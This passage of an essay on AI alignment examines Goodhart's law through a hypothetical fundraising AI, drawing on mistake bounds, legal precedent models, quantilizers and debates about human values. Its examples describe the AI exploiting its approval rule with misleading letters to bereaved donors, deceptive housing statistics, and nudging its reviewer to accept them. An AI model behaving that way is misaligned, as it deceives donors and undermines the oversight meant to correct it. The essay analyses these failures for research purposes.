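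Demski also wants the system to learn the patterns in the errors that people correct, so that it can avoid similar errors. This might have helped with the bereavement letters. After several rulings against its most profitable letters, the AI could have learned that an unusually high return is a warning sign.

Demski compares this to learning a language. Children hear plenty of mistakes and nobody can state all the rules of grammar, yet almost everyone learns to speak correctly. The comparison shows that a learner can do better than its feedback, but it is weaker evidence about AI because children have the same kind of brain as the people who correct them.

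Demski has sketched a mathematical design for such a system, but found it did not meet his own requirements. The design turns each piece of feedback into a permanent update, so the system cannot fully reinterpret what people told it. The case for precedents is also that people judge specific situations better than they state general principles, but his remedy relies on their advice about how a system should learn, which is more abstract than any principle about fundraising. People giving such advice may miss problems they would notice at once in an actual letter.

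### The comparison with courts

Courts already correct general rules case by case. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (Caputo, 2024) uses Hart's example of a town rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, baby strollers, an ambulance on its way to a heart attack victim, or a military truck that the town wants to mount as a memorial. Longer definitions don't solve the problem, because they contain new terms that need defining.

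Hart called the settled cases the core of the rule and the disputed ones its penumbra. In the penumbra, a judge must use discretion and consider the rule's purpose and the circumstances. The decision becomes a precedent, and later judges place new disputes by comparing them with decided ones. Caputo writes that this fills out the "map of meaning", so people can predict how courts will apply the rule while courts keep some freedom to handle truly novel cases.

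The penumbra closely resembles the edge of the extension rule. Legal precedents also fit many possible rules, and companies pay lawyers to look for the gaps, yet the law remains usable. As Caputo notes, precedent can bind judges to decisions they disagree with, but its hold is not absolute. The US Supreme Court, for example, overruled its own abortion precedents in 2022.

But in court, when several rules fit the precedents equally well, a human judge chooses between them based on considerations such as justice or policy and gives reasons that guide later judges. Under the precedent proposal, the AI makes this choice using its extension rule, and a human rules only if the AI asks or somebody objects. An AI can also write thousands of letters in an afternoon, while a lawsuit can take months to produce one decision.

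Caputo suggests that language models could write example cases for people to rule on, but he warns that models may mostly produce cases near the core of a word's meaning. An AI that searches for profitable exploits tends to find cases far from that core, so it would supply the missing ones. But new rulings may not correct the rule fast enough to keep up with a search that keeps returning to the rule's errors.

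### At most ten mistakes

The theory of *online learning* gives a partial answer. In this setting, a learner receives cases one at a time, gives a verdict on each, and then finds out whether the verdict was right. Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, describes the halving algorithm and proves a limit on how many mistakes it can make.

Suppose there are ten things that a reviewer might object to in a letter, such as a false statement, a misleading omission or an insult. The right rule forbids any letter that contains at least one thing she does object to. She may or may not object to each of the ten, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 candidate rules. The AI starts with all of them on a list and judges each new letter by a majority vote of the rules still on it. After each ruling, it removes every rule that disagrees with that ruling. The limit follows in five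 steps.

1. The list starts with 1,024 rules, one of which is right.
2. The AI follows the majority, so whenever its verdict is wrong, at least half of the rules on the list gave the same wrong verdict.
3. The ruling refutes those rules and the AI strikes them off, so each mistake leaves at most half of the list.
4. After *m* mistakes, at most 1,024/2*ᵐ* rules remain.
5. A correct ruling never refutes the right rule, so at least one rule always remains. Therefore 2*ᵐ* cannot exceed 1,024, and *m* cannot exceed 10.

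With *N* candidates, the limit is log₂ *N*. It grows slowly: a million times as many candidates would add only about 20 mistakes.

The proof holds wherever the letters come from. An adversary may choose them, and *Lecture 14* (Krishnamurthy, 2017), a set of university notes, explains that the adversary may adapt each choice to everything the learner has done so far. A search for profitable errors can be no worse than such an adversary, so correction does not fail merely because the search concentrates on the edge of the rule. The humans don't have to rule on every letter, because Littlestone's proof also covers a version that shortens the list only after a mistake.

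Littlestone also links the bound to a different way of learning, in which the learner proposes a complete rule and somebody either confirms it or produces a case it gets wrong. A learner that makes at most 10 mistakes needs at most 11 proposals to find the right rule exactly. This is the defenders' point about exploits in mathematical form, because an exploit is a case the rule gets wrong. The match is imperfect, since a search for donations finds only profitable letters that the rule wrongly permits, and never an honest letter that it wrongly forbids.

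### Voting and settling on one rule

The limit of ten mistakes depends on the majority vote. *Lecture 23* (Goel, 2023), another set of university notes, describes a learner that adopts any surviving rule and drops it when a ruling refutes it. With 1,024 candidates, this learner can make 1,023 mistakes. If each of the 1,023 wrong rules permits a different misleading letter and is otherwise right, an AI that adopted the rules one after another could send all 1,023 letters. Under a majority vote, it would send at most one, because nearly every rule on the list forbids any given misleading letter.

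Ordinary training looks more like Goel's learner, since it produces a single model rather than taking a vote among all the rules that fit. The full vote is also impractical. With 1,000 features instead of ten, the list would start with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rules, far more than any computer could store.

The rule in the charity example forbids a letter that has any of a few objectionable features. For rules of this type, Littlestone found a method that needs no list. It starts by giving every feature a weight of 1, and it forbids a letter if the weights of the letter's features add up to more than half the total number of features. If it wrongly permits a letter, it doubles the weights of that letter's features, and if it wrongly forbids a letter, it sets the weights of that letter's features to zero.

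If *k* of *n* features matter, the method makes at most 2*k* log₂ *n* + 2 mistakes. With three relevant features, the limit is 61 mistakes when there are 1,000 features in total and 121 when there are a million. Irrelevant features therefore add few mistakes, which partly answers the worry that any two cases are alike and different in endlessly many respects. But the AI must record the relevant features, and few human standards are as simple as a list of forbidden features.

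### When the right rule is missing or the ruling is wrong

The proof assumes that the right rule is among the candidates. Suppose none of the ten possible objections concerns the reader's state of mind. Then none of the ten applies to an accurate, polite letter to a new widow, so all the remaining rules permit it. The reviewer forbids it, so her ruling refutes every candidate.

Goel describes a more forgiving method called weighted majority. Each rule has a weight, which the AI halves, rather than striking the rule off, when the rule disagrees with a ruling. If the best of *N* candidates disagrees with *M*\* rulings, the AI's verdicts disagree with at most 2.41(*M*\* + log₂ *N*) rulings. With 1,024 candidates and a best rule that errs five times, the limit is 36. But if the best rule errs on one letter in 100, *M*\* grows with the number of letters, so the limit reaches 265 after 10,000 letters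 and keeps rising.

Someone also has to notice each mistake and rule on it correctly. An unnoticed mistake removes no rules from the list, so the AI can repeat it indefinitely. If the reviewer wrongly approves a misleading letter, the halving algorithm removes the right rule and never restores it. Weighted majority handles an occasional wrong ruling better, because the right rule loses only half its weight and can recover. This partly follows Demski's principle that no feedback is final, but it would not help if the reviewer made the same mistake every time.

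Delay also matters, because the theory assumes that each ruling comes before the next letter. If the AI sends 1,000 letters before each ruling, it could repeat each of the ten mistakes 1,000 times, for a total of 10,000 bad letters.

The charity also can't use the bound to predict when the mistakes will come. Krishnamurthy gives the example of an adversary who supplies easy cases for the first half of the sequence and hard ones afterward. A fundraising AI could have a clean record for years because its letters were ordinary, then make most of its mistakes after it gained access to death notices.

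### Mistakes without end

Some rules depend on a cut-off instead of a list of features. For example, the reviewer might allow letters to the bereaved once enough time has passed. If there are 1,024 possible cut-offs, one for each whole number of days, an adversary can force any learner to make all ten mistakes, as one of Littlestone's examples shows. The adversary always asks about the middle of the range still in doubt and declares the learner's answer wrong, which it can do because either answer is consistent with some remaining cut-off.

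If time is continuous, the adversary can keep forcing mistakes forever. Goel uses this case to show that a rule which is easy to learn from randomly drawn examples may be impossible to learn with a finite number of mistakes when an adversary picks the cases. The AI's own search could have the same effect as an adversary. If earlier letters raise more money, the AI will write at the earliest moment its current rule permits, which is where the rule is in doubt.

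However, the range in doubt halves with each mistake. After ten mistakes, a range of 1,024 days has shrunk to one day, and after 20 to about 84 seconds. Nobody is much worse off because a letter arrived 84 seconds too early. So even an endless series of mistakes can do limited harm if the harm depends on the distance from the cut-off. But the shrinking range doesn't limit harm that jumps at the cut-off, as when a car goes slightly too fast for a bend and leaves the road.

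### What the mistakes cost

The halving bound counts all mistakes equally, so ten clumsy letters count as worse than one that destroys the charity's reputation. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that most learning algorithms with formal guarantees assume that every mistake is recoverable, and essentially learn by trying every kind of behavior. Limiting the total to ten mistakes is little help if the first one is irreparable.

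*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) measures what is lost when a robot optimizes a proxy that includes only some of the attributes a person cares about. In the paper's model, resources are limited, so the robot eventually takes them away from whatever the proxy leaves out. In one example, the designer of a content feed cares about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, but the proxy includes only the first two. The designer's utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100.

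Suppose revenue and engagement each start at 1, diversity and well-being each start at 7, and none can fall below zero. The total is 16. As the robot shifts resources toward revenue and engagement, the total can rise to 20, with every attribute at 5. If the robot continues, diversity and well-being fall to zero, revenue and engagement each reach about 7.1, and the total drops to 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under fairly general conditions, optimizing any fixed proxy that omits some attributes leads to arbitrarily large losses if those attributes can fall far enough.

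The result changes if the person can regularly replace the proxy in response to the current state of the world. The robot can then, at least in theory, produce value for the person even under adversarial assumptions. In the content feed, the designer could add diversity and well-being to the proxy when the total reached 20. This supports the defenders' claim that an updated proxy can succeed where every incomplete fixed one fails. But the robot in the model changes the world gradually, which gives the person time to respond. A fundraising AI could write to every household in the country overnight, before the reviewer had time to respond.

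### Conditions for the reply to succeed

The reply depends on these conditions:

- **The AI can learn a good enough rule.** Some rule within its reach must match the reviewer's judgment closely, including on kinds of exploit that nobody has yet imagined.
- **People notice the exploits.** The charity learned of the misleading success story only because a donor happened to visit.
- **The rulings are correct, or people can undo them.** A wrong ruling that nobody can revisit may remove the right rule for good.
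- **Each ruling reaches beyond near-copies of its case.** The refund experiments by Yao and colleagues give some reason to doubt that it will.
- **The AI takes account of the other rules that still fit.** If it settles on one at a time, the number of mistakes may grow with the number of candidates instead of its logarithm.
- **Rulings keep pace with the search.** The AI must not repeat an exploit thousands of times, or move on to several new ones, before a human has ruled on the first.
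- **The harm done before a ruling is limited and reversible.** Where it isn't, the AI has to ask before it acts.

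## Using precedents as limits instead of a score

Critics and defenders of precedents both expect the AI to judge every new case itself and then look for the best action its verdicts permit. A third position is that the proxy problem comes from extrapolating and maximizing, and that a precedent base requires neither. The AI could treat past rulings as limits, following them where they settle a case and asking a human where they don't. It could pick a good permitted action without searching for the best one.

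Using precedents as limits only works if there is an exact account of when a past ruling settles a new case. Researchers in AI and law have developed one.

### When a past case settles a new one

In the 1980s Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley built HYPO, a program that generated arguments about trade secret disputes by comparing them with past cases. Prakken explains in *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint* that HYPO and a later program, CATO, produced debates like those between good lawyers but did not work out who should win. In 2011 the philosopher John Horty started a line of research on when past decisions force the outcome of a new case.

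The theory describes each case by its *factors*, which are facts that tend to favor one outcome. For example, the subject's consent is a factor for allowing a fundraising letter. Unlike the conditions of a rule, a factor doesn't decide a case alone, and someone has to weigh it against the factors on the other side.

In Horty's *result model*, a precedent binds only cases that are at least as strong for the same outcome. Suppose a past case was decided for one side, with factors *X* for that side and factors *Y* against it. A new case must go the same way if it has every factor in *X* and no opposing factor outside *Y*. Extra favorable factors or missing unfavorable ones only make the new case stronger.

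For example, suppose the charity's reviewer has allowed a letter that had its subject's consent, even though its emotive tone counted against it. The table shows how that ruling applies to four new letters.

| Letter | Factors for allowing | Factors against | Status under the result model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past case | Consent | Emotive tone | The reviewer allowed it |
| A | Consent, checked facts | Emotive tone | The AI must allow it |
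| B | Consent | None | The AI must allow it |
| C | Consent | Emotive tone, bereaved recipient | Not settled |
| D | Checked facts | Emotive tone | Not settled |

Letter C has an unfavorable factor that the past case lacked, and letter D has no consent. The AI asks about both. It doesn't estimate whether consent outweighs grief, so it doesn't need a rule that covers letters to the bereaved.

If the reviewer forbids letter C, the AI must also forbid a letter that has the same factors plus a false deadline. But if a letter to a bereaved recipient also had checked facts, the AI would have to ask the reviewer again.

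Sometimes a new case resembles precedents on both sides. In one of Prakken's trade secret examples, one plaintiff won against a defendant who had obtained the secret by deception, while another lost even though the defendant had bribed an employee. Neither precedent settles a new dispute that involves bribery but also security measures and a product that competitors could reverse-engineer.

Prakken proves that when two opposing precedents both differ from the new case in ways that matter, neither set of differences contains the other. Comparing the sets therefore never shows that one precedent is closer. Counting the differences instead would let two trivial ones outweigh one serious one. The Case Law Grounding system always reaches a verdict, so it decides many cases that the result model would leave to a human.

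### Ranking the stated reason

The result model ignores why people decided as they did. In Horty's *reason model*, a precedent also includes a reason, which consists of one or more favorable factors that the decision-maker considered enough to outweigh all the opposing ones. The ruling ranks the reason above those opposing factors, and later decisions must not contradict that ranking. A new case must go the same way if it contains the reason and no opposing factor that was absent from the precedent. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) treats the result model as the special case in which the reason includes every favorable factor.

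Suppose the reviewer forbids letter C and gives the recipient's bereavement as her reason. Her ruling ranks bereavement above consent. The AI must then forbid a letter to a bereaved recipient even if it has consent and a neutral tone. The result model would leave that case undecided because the letter lacks letter C's emotive tone.

A ruling settles more new cases under the reason model than under the result model, so a badly chosen reason can do more harm. If the reviewer allowed letter A and gave only "checked facts" as her reason, the AI would have to allow an equally emotive letter about a client who had never consented. The result model would not settle whether to allow this letter. The charity could prevent the mistake by listing "no consent" as a factor against allowing a letter, and then the reason model would not settle the case either. Prakken discusses this choice and cites Horty's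 suggestion to decide for each factor separately whether its absence should favor the other side.

People also contradict themselves. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example in which a defendant wins a case that is weaker for the defense than one the plaintiff won. The two precedents then require a third case to be decided for both sides. Under the result model, such a conflict affects only cases that both precedents cover. Under Prakken's version of the reason model, a single contradiction forces both outcomes in every case, which makes the precedent base useless. Canavotto's *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* studies a more general version, suggested by Horty, that still works sensibly when precedents conflict. A simpler option, for a system that can ask, is to show the reviewer the conflicting rulings.

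### Building norms one decision at a time

Horty and the philosopher Ilaria Canavotto have proposed this form of reasoning as a way to give machines norms. In a talk on their work, *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning*, Canavotto (2023) described gradually building a body of norms from many people's decisions about particular circumstances. Her example application was a robot childminder.

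Horty gives an example of household decisions that such a robot might learn from. Two parents agree to respect each other's decisions about their children. Nine-year-old Emma has done her homework but hasn't finished dinner, and her mother lets her stay up to watch television because she is nine. The next night twelve-year-old Max asks for the same thing, but he has finished neither his dinner nor his homework. His father can refuse because of the homework, since Emma had done hers. He can't use the unfinished dinner as his reason, because the mother has already ranked being nine or older above it.

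Together, the parents have ranked several reasons without writing a bedtime policy. A robot could apply those rankings the next night. If a child had done the homework but was ill, the robot would have to ask the parents.

Horty also helps lead a project on acquiring norms for AI, described in the Vienna Science and Technology Fund's *Information and Communication Technology Call 2023*. One of the project's concerns is that machine learning makes a system's decisions harder to justify. Under the reason model, the AI can justify a permission by pointing to the ruling that requires it.

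Researchers can also give reasons numerical weights. In *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit combine weighted reasons with machine learning. Weights can produce a verdict on every case, but they bring back the problem of extrapolation. Suppose consent has a weight of 3 and an emotive tone a weight of 1, which fits the reviewer's first ruling. That ruling is consistent both with a bereavement weight of 1, which means letter C passes, and with a weight of 4, which means it fails.

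### Acting only inside what people have approved

Some researchers respond to the nearest unblocked strategy by recommending *conservative categories*. The AI acts only within kinds of action that people have approved, instead of doing anything they haven't forbidden. The two approaches differ most on cases that nobody has considered. A ban on false deadlines does not cover the truthful deadline for a matching offer that the donor renews every Monday, so an AI that follows a list of bans can use it. An AI with a conservative category would need to find an approved case that covers the deadline, and would ask if it found none.

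Such a category stays close to the approved examples. Suppose the reviewer has allowed letters to relatives 30, 60 and 90 days after a death, and has forbidden one after 2 days. An ordinary classifier might put the boundary halfway between 2 and 30, at 16 days. A conservative one would allow nothing before day 30.

The result model gives the same limit if everyone agrees that more time favors allowing the letter. AI and law researchers call a feature that varies by degree a *dimension*. Prakken criticizes models that require someone to say which side each value of a dimension favors, because it is often hard to know whether a value such as 40 days counts for or against a letter. His alternative only requires people to specify which direction of change favors each side. The AI can then send a letter after 45 days but must ask before sending one after 29.

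The AI described earlier, which searched for the right waiting time, could make an endless series of ever smaller mistakes. With a conservative limit, it would ask a question each time instead of making the mistake.

The result model can still be less cautious than a conservative category. If a letter has consent, checked facts and a neutral tone, it is stronger than the original precedent on every listed factor, so the model requires the AI to allow it, even if the AI sends it to the same person 400 times. A conservative category based on ordinary mailings could exclude that, but only if someone first decides that actions must resemble the approved ones in frequency.

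### Choosing from the better options

Limits on what the AI may do don't stop it from searching hard within them. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer*, which samples from the better options instead of taking the best.

A quantilizer needs a base distribution, a measure of usefulness and a fraction *q*. The base distribution gives the probability *γ*(*x*) of each action *x* under some process that people already trust. For the charity, this could be the distribution of letters its own staff write, and the measure of usefulness could be expected donations. The quantilizer works in three steps.

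1. It ranks the actions by usefulness.
2. It keeps the top actions that together make up a fraction *q* of the base probability.
3. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

With *q* = 0.1, the AI chooses at random from the top tenth of the letters that staff would write. Each letter it keeps becomes 1/*q* = 10 times as probable as before, and the rest get probability zero. If the cutoff falls within one letter's probability, only the part above the cutoff is multiplied by 10. So no action has a probability *Q*(*x*) above *γ*(*x*)/*q*.

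This gives a bound on expected harm. Let *c*(*x*) be the harm from action *x*, which is never negative. Then

E*Q*[*c*] = Σ *Q*(*x*) *c*(*x*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *γ*(*x*) *c*(*x*) = E*γ*[*c*]/*q*.

If staff letters cause an average of $2 of harm each and *q* = 0.1, the AI's letters cause an average of at most $20 each. The designers don't need to know what the harm is or how to detect it. Taylor also proved that no other way of choosing has higher average usefulness while guaranteeing this bound for every possible kind of harm.

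The bound helps with the earlier example, where 10 of the 710 permitted letters are misleading and the letter that raises the most money could be misleading 98 percent of the time. If all 710 are equally likely under the base distribution, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 chooses among 71 letters. At most 10 of these are misleading, so the chance of sending one is at most 14 percent, however much money they raise. With *q* = 0.5, the chance is at most 2.8 percent.

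Choosing a letter at random from the top tenth raises less money than choosing the best one. If the amounts raised followed a bell curve, the random choice would raise about 1.75 standard deviations more than the average letter, compared with about 3.1 for the best of 710.

The protection also weakens as *q* shrinks. With *q* = 1/71, the AI would choose among only 10 letters, all of which could be misleading. Best-of-*n* sampling has a similar bound, since picking the best of *n* answers makes any answer at most *n* times as probable. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured is compatible with this bound, which at *n* = 60,000 allows up to 60,000 times the original harm.

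The base distribution limits how safe a quantilizer can be. If staff never write to people in the two weeks after a death, the AI won't either. But if staff often exaggerate, the AI may exaggerate more. Long plans are also riskier if the AI quantilizes each choice separately. With *q* = 0.1, some sequences of ten choices could become 10¹⁰ times as probable as they were for the staff. Quantilizing once over whole plans avoids this, but the designers then need a distribution of trusted plans.

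### How many cases stay open

A system that asks for a ruling whenever precedents don't settle a case may ask so often that it is useless. How often it asks depends on how many cases each ruling covers, and that number is easy to calculate when the list of factors is small.

Suppose a charity recognizes five factors for allowing a letter and five against, which makes 1,024 possible combinations. The reviewer allows a letter with three factors for it and two against. Under the result model, this ruling settles 16 combinations, or 1.6 percent. Under the reason model, it settles 64, or about 6 percent, if she gives a single factor as her reason. If she instead allows a letter with only one factor for it and four against, the ruling settles 256, or 25 percent, under either model.

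The charity can therefore save effort by asking the reviewer about difficult letters. If bereavement is the only factor that matters to her, two well-chosen rulings settle every case. In one, she allows a letter that has nothing in its favor and every fault except a bereaved recipient. In the other, she forbids a letter whose only fault is that the recipient is bereaved.

Other standards require far more rulings. Suppose a factor favors a letter when it is a good feature the letter has or a bad one it lacks, and the reviewer allows letters that at least five of the ten factors favor. There are 252 combinations with exactly five factors in the letter's favor and 210 with exactly four. Under the result model, only a ruling on that exact combination can settle each of these, so she must rule on all 462. With 20 factors and a threshold of ten, she must rule on 352,716.

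Real letters probably cluster in a few common combinations, so the AI might seldom meet most of the others. Rulings on *intermediate factors*, which for the charity might include whether a recipient is vulnerable, could also help. Canavotto and Horty's *The Importance of Intermediate Factors* develops a model in which past rulings on these factors also constrain later ones. A ruling that someone newly widowed is vulnerable would apply to every kind of letter sent to such people.

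None of this guarantees that there will be few questions. Limits suit work in which cases repeat and delays do little harm, which may well include a charity's mailings. They are much less suitable for an AI that must act within seconds in unfamiliar situations.

### Recognizing the factors

Prakken's proofs begin with a list of the factors in each case. In practice a learned model would probably have to read a letter, its mailing list and the charity's records to identify those factors. That model is also a proxy, with mistakes that the AI's search can find.

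Suppose the model has learned to recognize bereaved recipients from death notices. The AI finds that people whose joint membership recently became a single one donate a lot. Many are widows and widowers, but the model does not detect that they are bereaved. A letter to them therefore looks exactly like the reviewer's original precedent, and the result model requires the AI to allow it.

Defenders can answer that recognizing a factor is a narrower task than judging a letter, and that people can often check the answer. For example, a signed form can prove consent, and records can show how long ago someone died. When the system looks for permission, it can also count a favorable factor only with proof and count an unfavorable one unless evidence rules it out. Errors would then usually lead to extra questions instead of bad letters. This works well for consent and dates, but it helps less with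 an emotive tone or a misleading impression, because the evidence for those is the letter itself.

A missing factor is harder to deal with than a misread one. If nobody has put bereavement on the list, letter C has the same factors as the original precedent, so the AI doesn't ask. The reviewer can add the factor only after somebody notices the problem.

Every case differs from the AI's precedents in some unlisted way, so an AI that asked about every such difference would have to ask about every case. It therefore has to judge which differences might matter, and that judgment is itself a small extension rule. This rule is easier to apply than the original one, because the AI only has to recognize that a difference could matter, not decide whether the letter is acceptable. But if the AI wrongly decides that a difference is irrelevant, it acts without asking.

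### Searching for the most lenient ruling

Even with the right factors, an AI that maximizes donations treats the precedents as a filter and looks for the most profitable letter they permit. Under the result model, every letter the filter permits is at least as strong as some letter that the reviewer allowed. So if the list of factors is complete and the AI reads them correctly, the worst letter it can find is about as bad as the worst one she approved. A learned extension rule doesn't guarantee this, because it may make errors on letters far from anything a human has seen.

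The most lenient ruling sets the floor. Suppose a busy reviewer mistakenly approves a letter with one factor for it and four against, including a false deadline and a bereaved recipient. That approval permits a quarter of all combinations of factors, and if such letters raise the most money, the AI will keep writing them. Mistakes therefore do the most damage in the difficult cases where a ruling also saves the most questions.

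One remedy is to make a permission depend on more than one ruling. Caputo limits his essay to common law precedent, but suggests that alignment researchers might explore *jurisprudence constante*, a civil law doctrine under which a consistent series of decisions carries weight that a single decision does not. The charity could require three reviewers to approve a difficult letter before it becomes a precedent. If each reviewer wrongly approves one bad letter in 20, and their mistakes are independent, all three will approve only one bad letter in 8,000. The protection is much weaker if the reviewers share a blind spot, such as a tolerance for sad stories that are not quite typical.

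Quantilization would reduce the damage from the remaining mistakes. If the charity's staff rarely write letters like the one approved by mistake, the AI will also write such letters fairly rarely, even when they raise the most money.

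## What the rule is a proxy for when values are not settled

If a reviewer approves a dishonest letter by mistake, the AI can keep writing letters like it. But calling her approval a mistake assumes that something besides her ruling makes the letter wrong. Critics say the extension rule contains errors and defenders say new rulings correct them, so both need to explain what would make the rule wrong.

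On the *evidential view*, a ruling is fallible evidence of what is right, so the reviewer can be wrong about a letter. On the *constitutive view*, a ruling settles what is right until someone overrules it. The reviewer makes a letter acceptable by accepting it, much as an editor decides whether a magazine prints "adviser" or "advisor".

Each view fits some of the charity's rulings. If the reviewer decides that letters should address donors by their first names, there is probably no fact she could be wrong about. But she can be wrong about whether a letter gives donors a false belief, because that is a fact about the donors.

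The views differ on a misleading letter that the reviewer always approves. Suppose the charity housed 100 families last year. It later reached 40 of them, and 36 still had their homes. The AI writes that nine in ten of the families the charity reached are still housed. This is true, but families who have lost their homes are the hardest to reach, and most readers will assume the figure covers everyone. The letter is so persuasive that the reviewer approves every version without asking about the other 60 families.

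### Errors that more rulings cannot remove

On the evidential view, the reviewer's ruling on a letter *x* can be written as

*y*(*x*) = *v*(*x*) + *b*(*x*) + noise,

where *v* is the right verdict, *b* is her systematic error, and the noise averages out to zero. With enough rulings, an ideal learner removes the noise and converges on *v* + *b*. It never gets to *v*, because nothing in the rulings separates *v* from *b*.

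If the reviewer rules on each letter several times, taking the majority verdict will correct most of her random slips, but not her approval of the housing letter, which she gives every time.

Even perfect updating on the reviewer's rulings therefore leaves some exploits in place. If the extension rule wrongly permits 10 letters and she would forbid only nine of them, the rule will still permit the tenth, however many rulings she makes. To catch it, the charity needs a different kind of evidence, such as the findings of a second reviewer who checks each figure against the housing records.

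### Which ruling counts

On the constitutive view, the extension rule is a forecast of the next ruling, and the charity can measure its error. If the rule gives each of 100 letters a 90 percent chance of approval and the reviewer approves 60, the forecasts were 30 points too high. Goodhart's law still applies, because a search for letters with high forecasts favors those whose forecasts are too high. But updating works much better here, because each ruling is what the rule was meant to predict, so the charity can detect any systematic error from the rulings.

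The difficulty is to say which ruling the rule should forecast.

| What the rule should match | Verdict on the housing letter | How the AI could exploit this standard |
|---|---|---|
| The ruling she would give today | Allow | Use faults she doesn't notice |
| The ruling she would give after the AI has influenced her | Allow | Change what she is willing to accept |
| The ruling she would give on reflection, knowing about the other 60 families | Probably forbid | Use errors in the charity's estimate of that ruling |

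If today's ruling counts, the housing letter is acceptable and the AI has made no error. That is hard to believe, because the reviewer would probably object if she knew how the charity got its figure.

If a later ruling counts, the AI can make its forecasts come true by influencing the reviewer. It might attach a note to every draft saying that other charities calculate their figures the same way. After 50 notes, the reviewer may stop caring about missing families, and the forecast that she will approve such letters becomes more accurate. Yet the charity can't disregard every ruling the AI has influenced, because the AI may also have told her something true and important. Someone has to decide which kinds of influence are legitimate, and that is another question of value.

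A reflective ruling avoids both problems, but nobody can observe it directly. The charity has to estimate it from the rulings the reviewer actually gives, which makes those rulings fallible evidence again and brings back the systematic error. The constitutive view then has the same practical problem as the evidential view, though it still doesn't need a moral truth beyond human judgment. The two views also still differ in principle. If the reviewer learns about the 60 families, thinks it over and still approves, she may be wrong on the evidential view, but on the constitutive view the letter is acceptable unless somebody else, perhaps a donor, has the authority to overrule her.

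### Steiner's objection to true values

The usual statement of Goodhart's law compares a proxy with a person's true values. Charlie Steiner's *Goodhart: Endgame*, the closing summary of the forum series *Reducing Goodhart*, rejects the assumption that a person has a single set of true values. People are physical systems, and anyone who infers their preferences must first choose a way to model them and their surroundings. Even someone who knew the exact state of a person's brain could draw different conclusions about what that person wants, and several might be acceptable.

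Steiner calls the usual picture *Absolute Goodhart*. It treats human values as an almost impossibly small target, and since missing the target is bad, any attempt to teach values to an AI seems doomed. He replaces this picture with *Relative Goodhart*, in which people can only compare one set of inferred values with another.

The charity's reviewer might want donors to have accurate beliefs but lack the time to check every figure. Or she might want well-written letters whose sentences are all true. Both interpretations fit her rulings and imply the same verdict on most letters, but they imply different verdicts on the housing letter. A hard search would find more letters on which they differ. The theoretical arguments for Goodhart's law therefore still apply in Steiner's version, but as arguments about inferred values diverging from each other.

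Steiner also redefines bad behavior. In his account, an AI can go wrong by modeling people in a way they would object to, by settling disagreements between models in a way people don't like, or by pushing the world into a state where it no longer makes sense to describe people as having preferences. An AI that treated the reviewer's haste as one of her values would probably go wrong in the first way. To avoid this, the AI must learn how people want to be modeled, which it can only do by modeling them, and Steiner accepts this circularity.

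Steiner treats a ruling as one more piece of behavior to interpret. It doesn't settle anything, so his view is not the constitutive view. He also grants that assuming people have true values works well in simple cases, where they are plainly mistaken about what optimizing a proxy will do.

One objection is that the difficulty of inferring someone's values doesn't show that no correct answer exists. A second is that the usual argument assumes true values only to give the designer the best possible case. If a proxy fails even when there is a definite target, there is no reason to expect it to succeed without one. Steiner answers the pessimism by arguing that the AI can succeed by landing anywhere in a "fuzzy blob" of values that people could reasonably be said to have, rather than having to hit a single point.

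When values are not settled, what the rule is a proxy for depends on whether all the candidate values would be acceptable. A participant in the forum dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* imagines Alice, who wants a "flurgle" but isn't sure whether that means a chair, a petunia, a volcano or a whale. Bob gives her a petunia, but her uncertainty doesn't mean that any of the four would satisfy her. The other participant replies that training on a vast number of examples is more like a million rounds of twenty questions, which could rule out most of the wrong meanings.

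### How much agreement the critics need

Even if there are no unique true values, critics can say what a proxy gets wrong with much less than a complete account of value. Neth shows this in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophy paper that revises Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. In that model, maximizing a proxy drives whatever it omits to a minimum, and Neth asks when this makes the world worse.

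In one example, only happiness *x* and beauty *y* matter, and the total value is *x* + *y*. Neither can fall below zero, and limited resources require that 2*ˣ* + 2*ʸ* ≤ 20. The proxy counts only happiness. If both features start at 3, the total is 6. Maximizing the proxy reduces beauty to zero and raises happiness to about 4.25, so the total falls to about 4.25. But if both start at 2, the same optimization raises the total from 4 to about 4.25. In both cases, the result is below the best possible total of about 6.6.

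Neth calls the condition that separates the two cases *Actual Balance*. It holds if some feature the proxy omits is now above its minimum and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. When this condition holds, maximizing the proxy eventually leaves things worse than at the start.

Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, and the ranking may have gaps. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition instead requires values on a numerical scale, where only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. It also excludes any scale with a limit to how bad things can get.

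This makes the critics' argument compatible with much of what Steiner says. Two models of the reviewer may differ on how emotional a letter should be, but the argument applies under both if both rank the charity as it is now above one whose donors know nothing true about its work. The number of rulings may not matter either, because if the reviewer never responds to how the charity counted its families, that feature stays out of the proxy even after a million rulings. The constitutive view blocks the argument only if today's rulings are the standard, since a feature that doesn't affect those rulings then has no value.

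Neth is also skeptical of changing the proxy over time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee for this method assumes that people can measure every relevant feature and how much true value depends on each one, but people who could do that would hardly need a proxy. A more modest method is to stop optimizing when things get worse and then build a better proxy, but people may not notice in time or know the cause. If donations fell two years after the housing letters, the charity might blame a recession when its donors had stopped trusting it.

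### Large errors in familiar cases

The dialogue on biased ratings begins with a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that human raters make systematic, predictable errors, and that an AI that perfectly learned and maximized their ratings would kill them. One participant asks why a slightly inaccurate model of human values would be so dangerous. The other answers that Goodhart's law is about generalization, not approximation. An approximation is safe if it is close everywhere, but in many situations human ratings are far from what people want.

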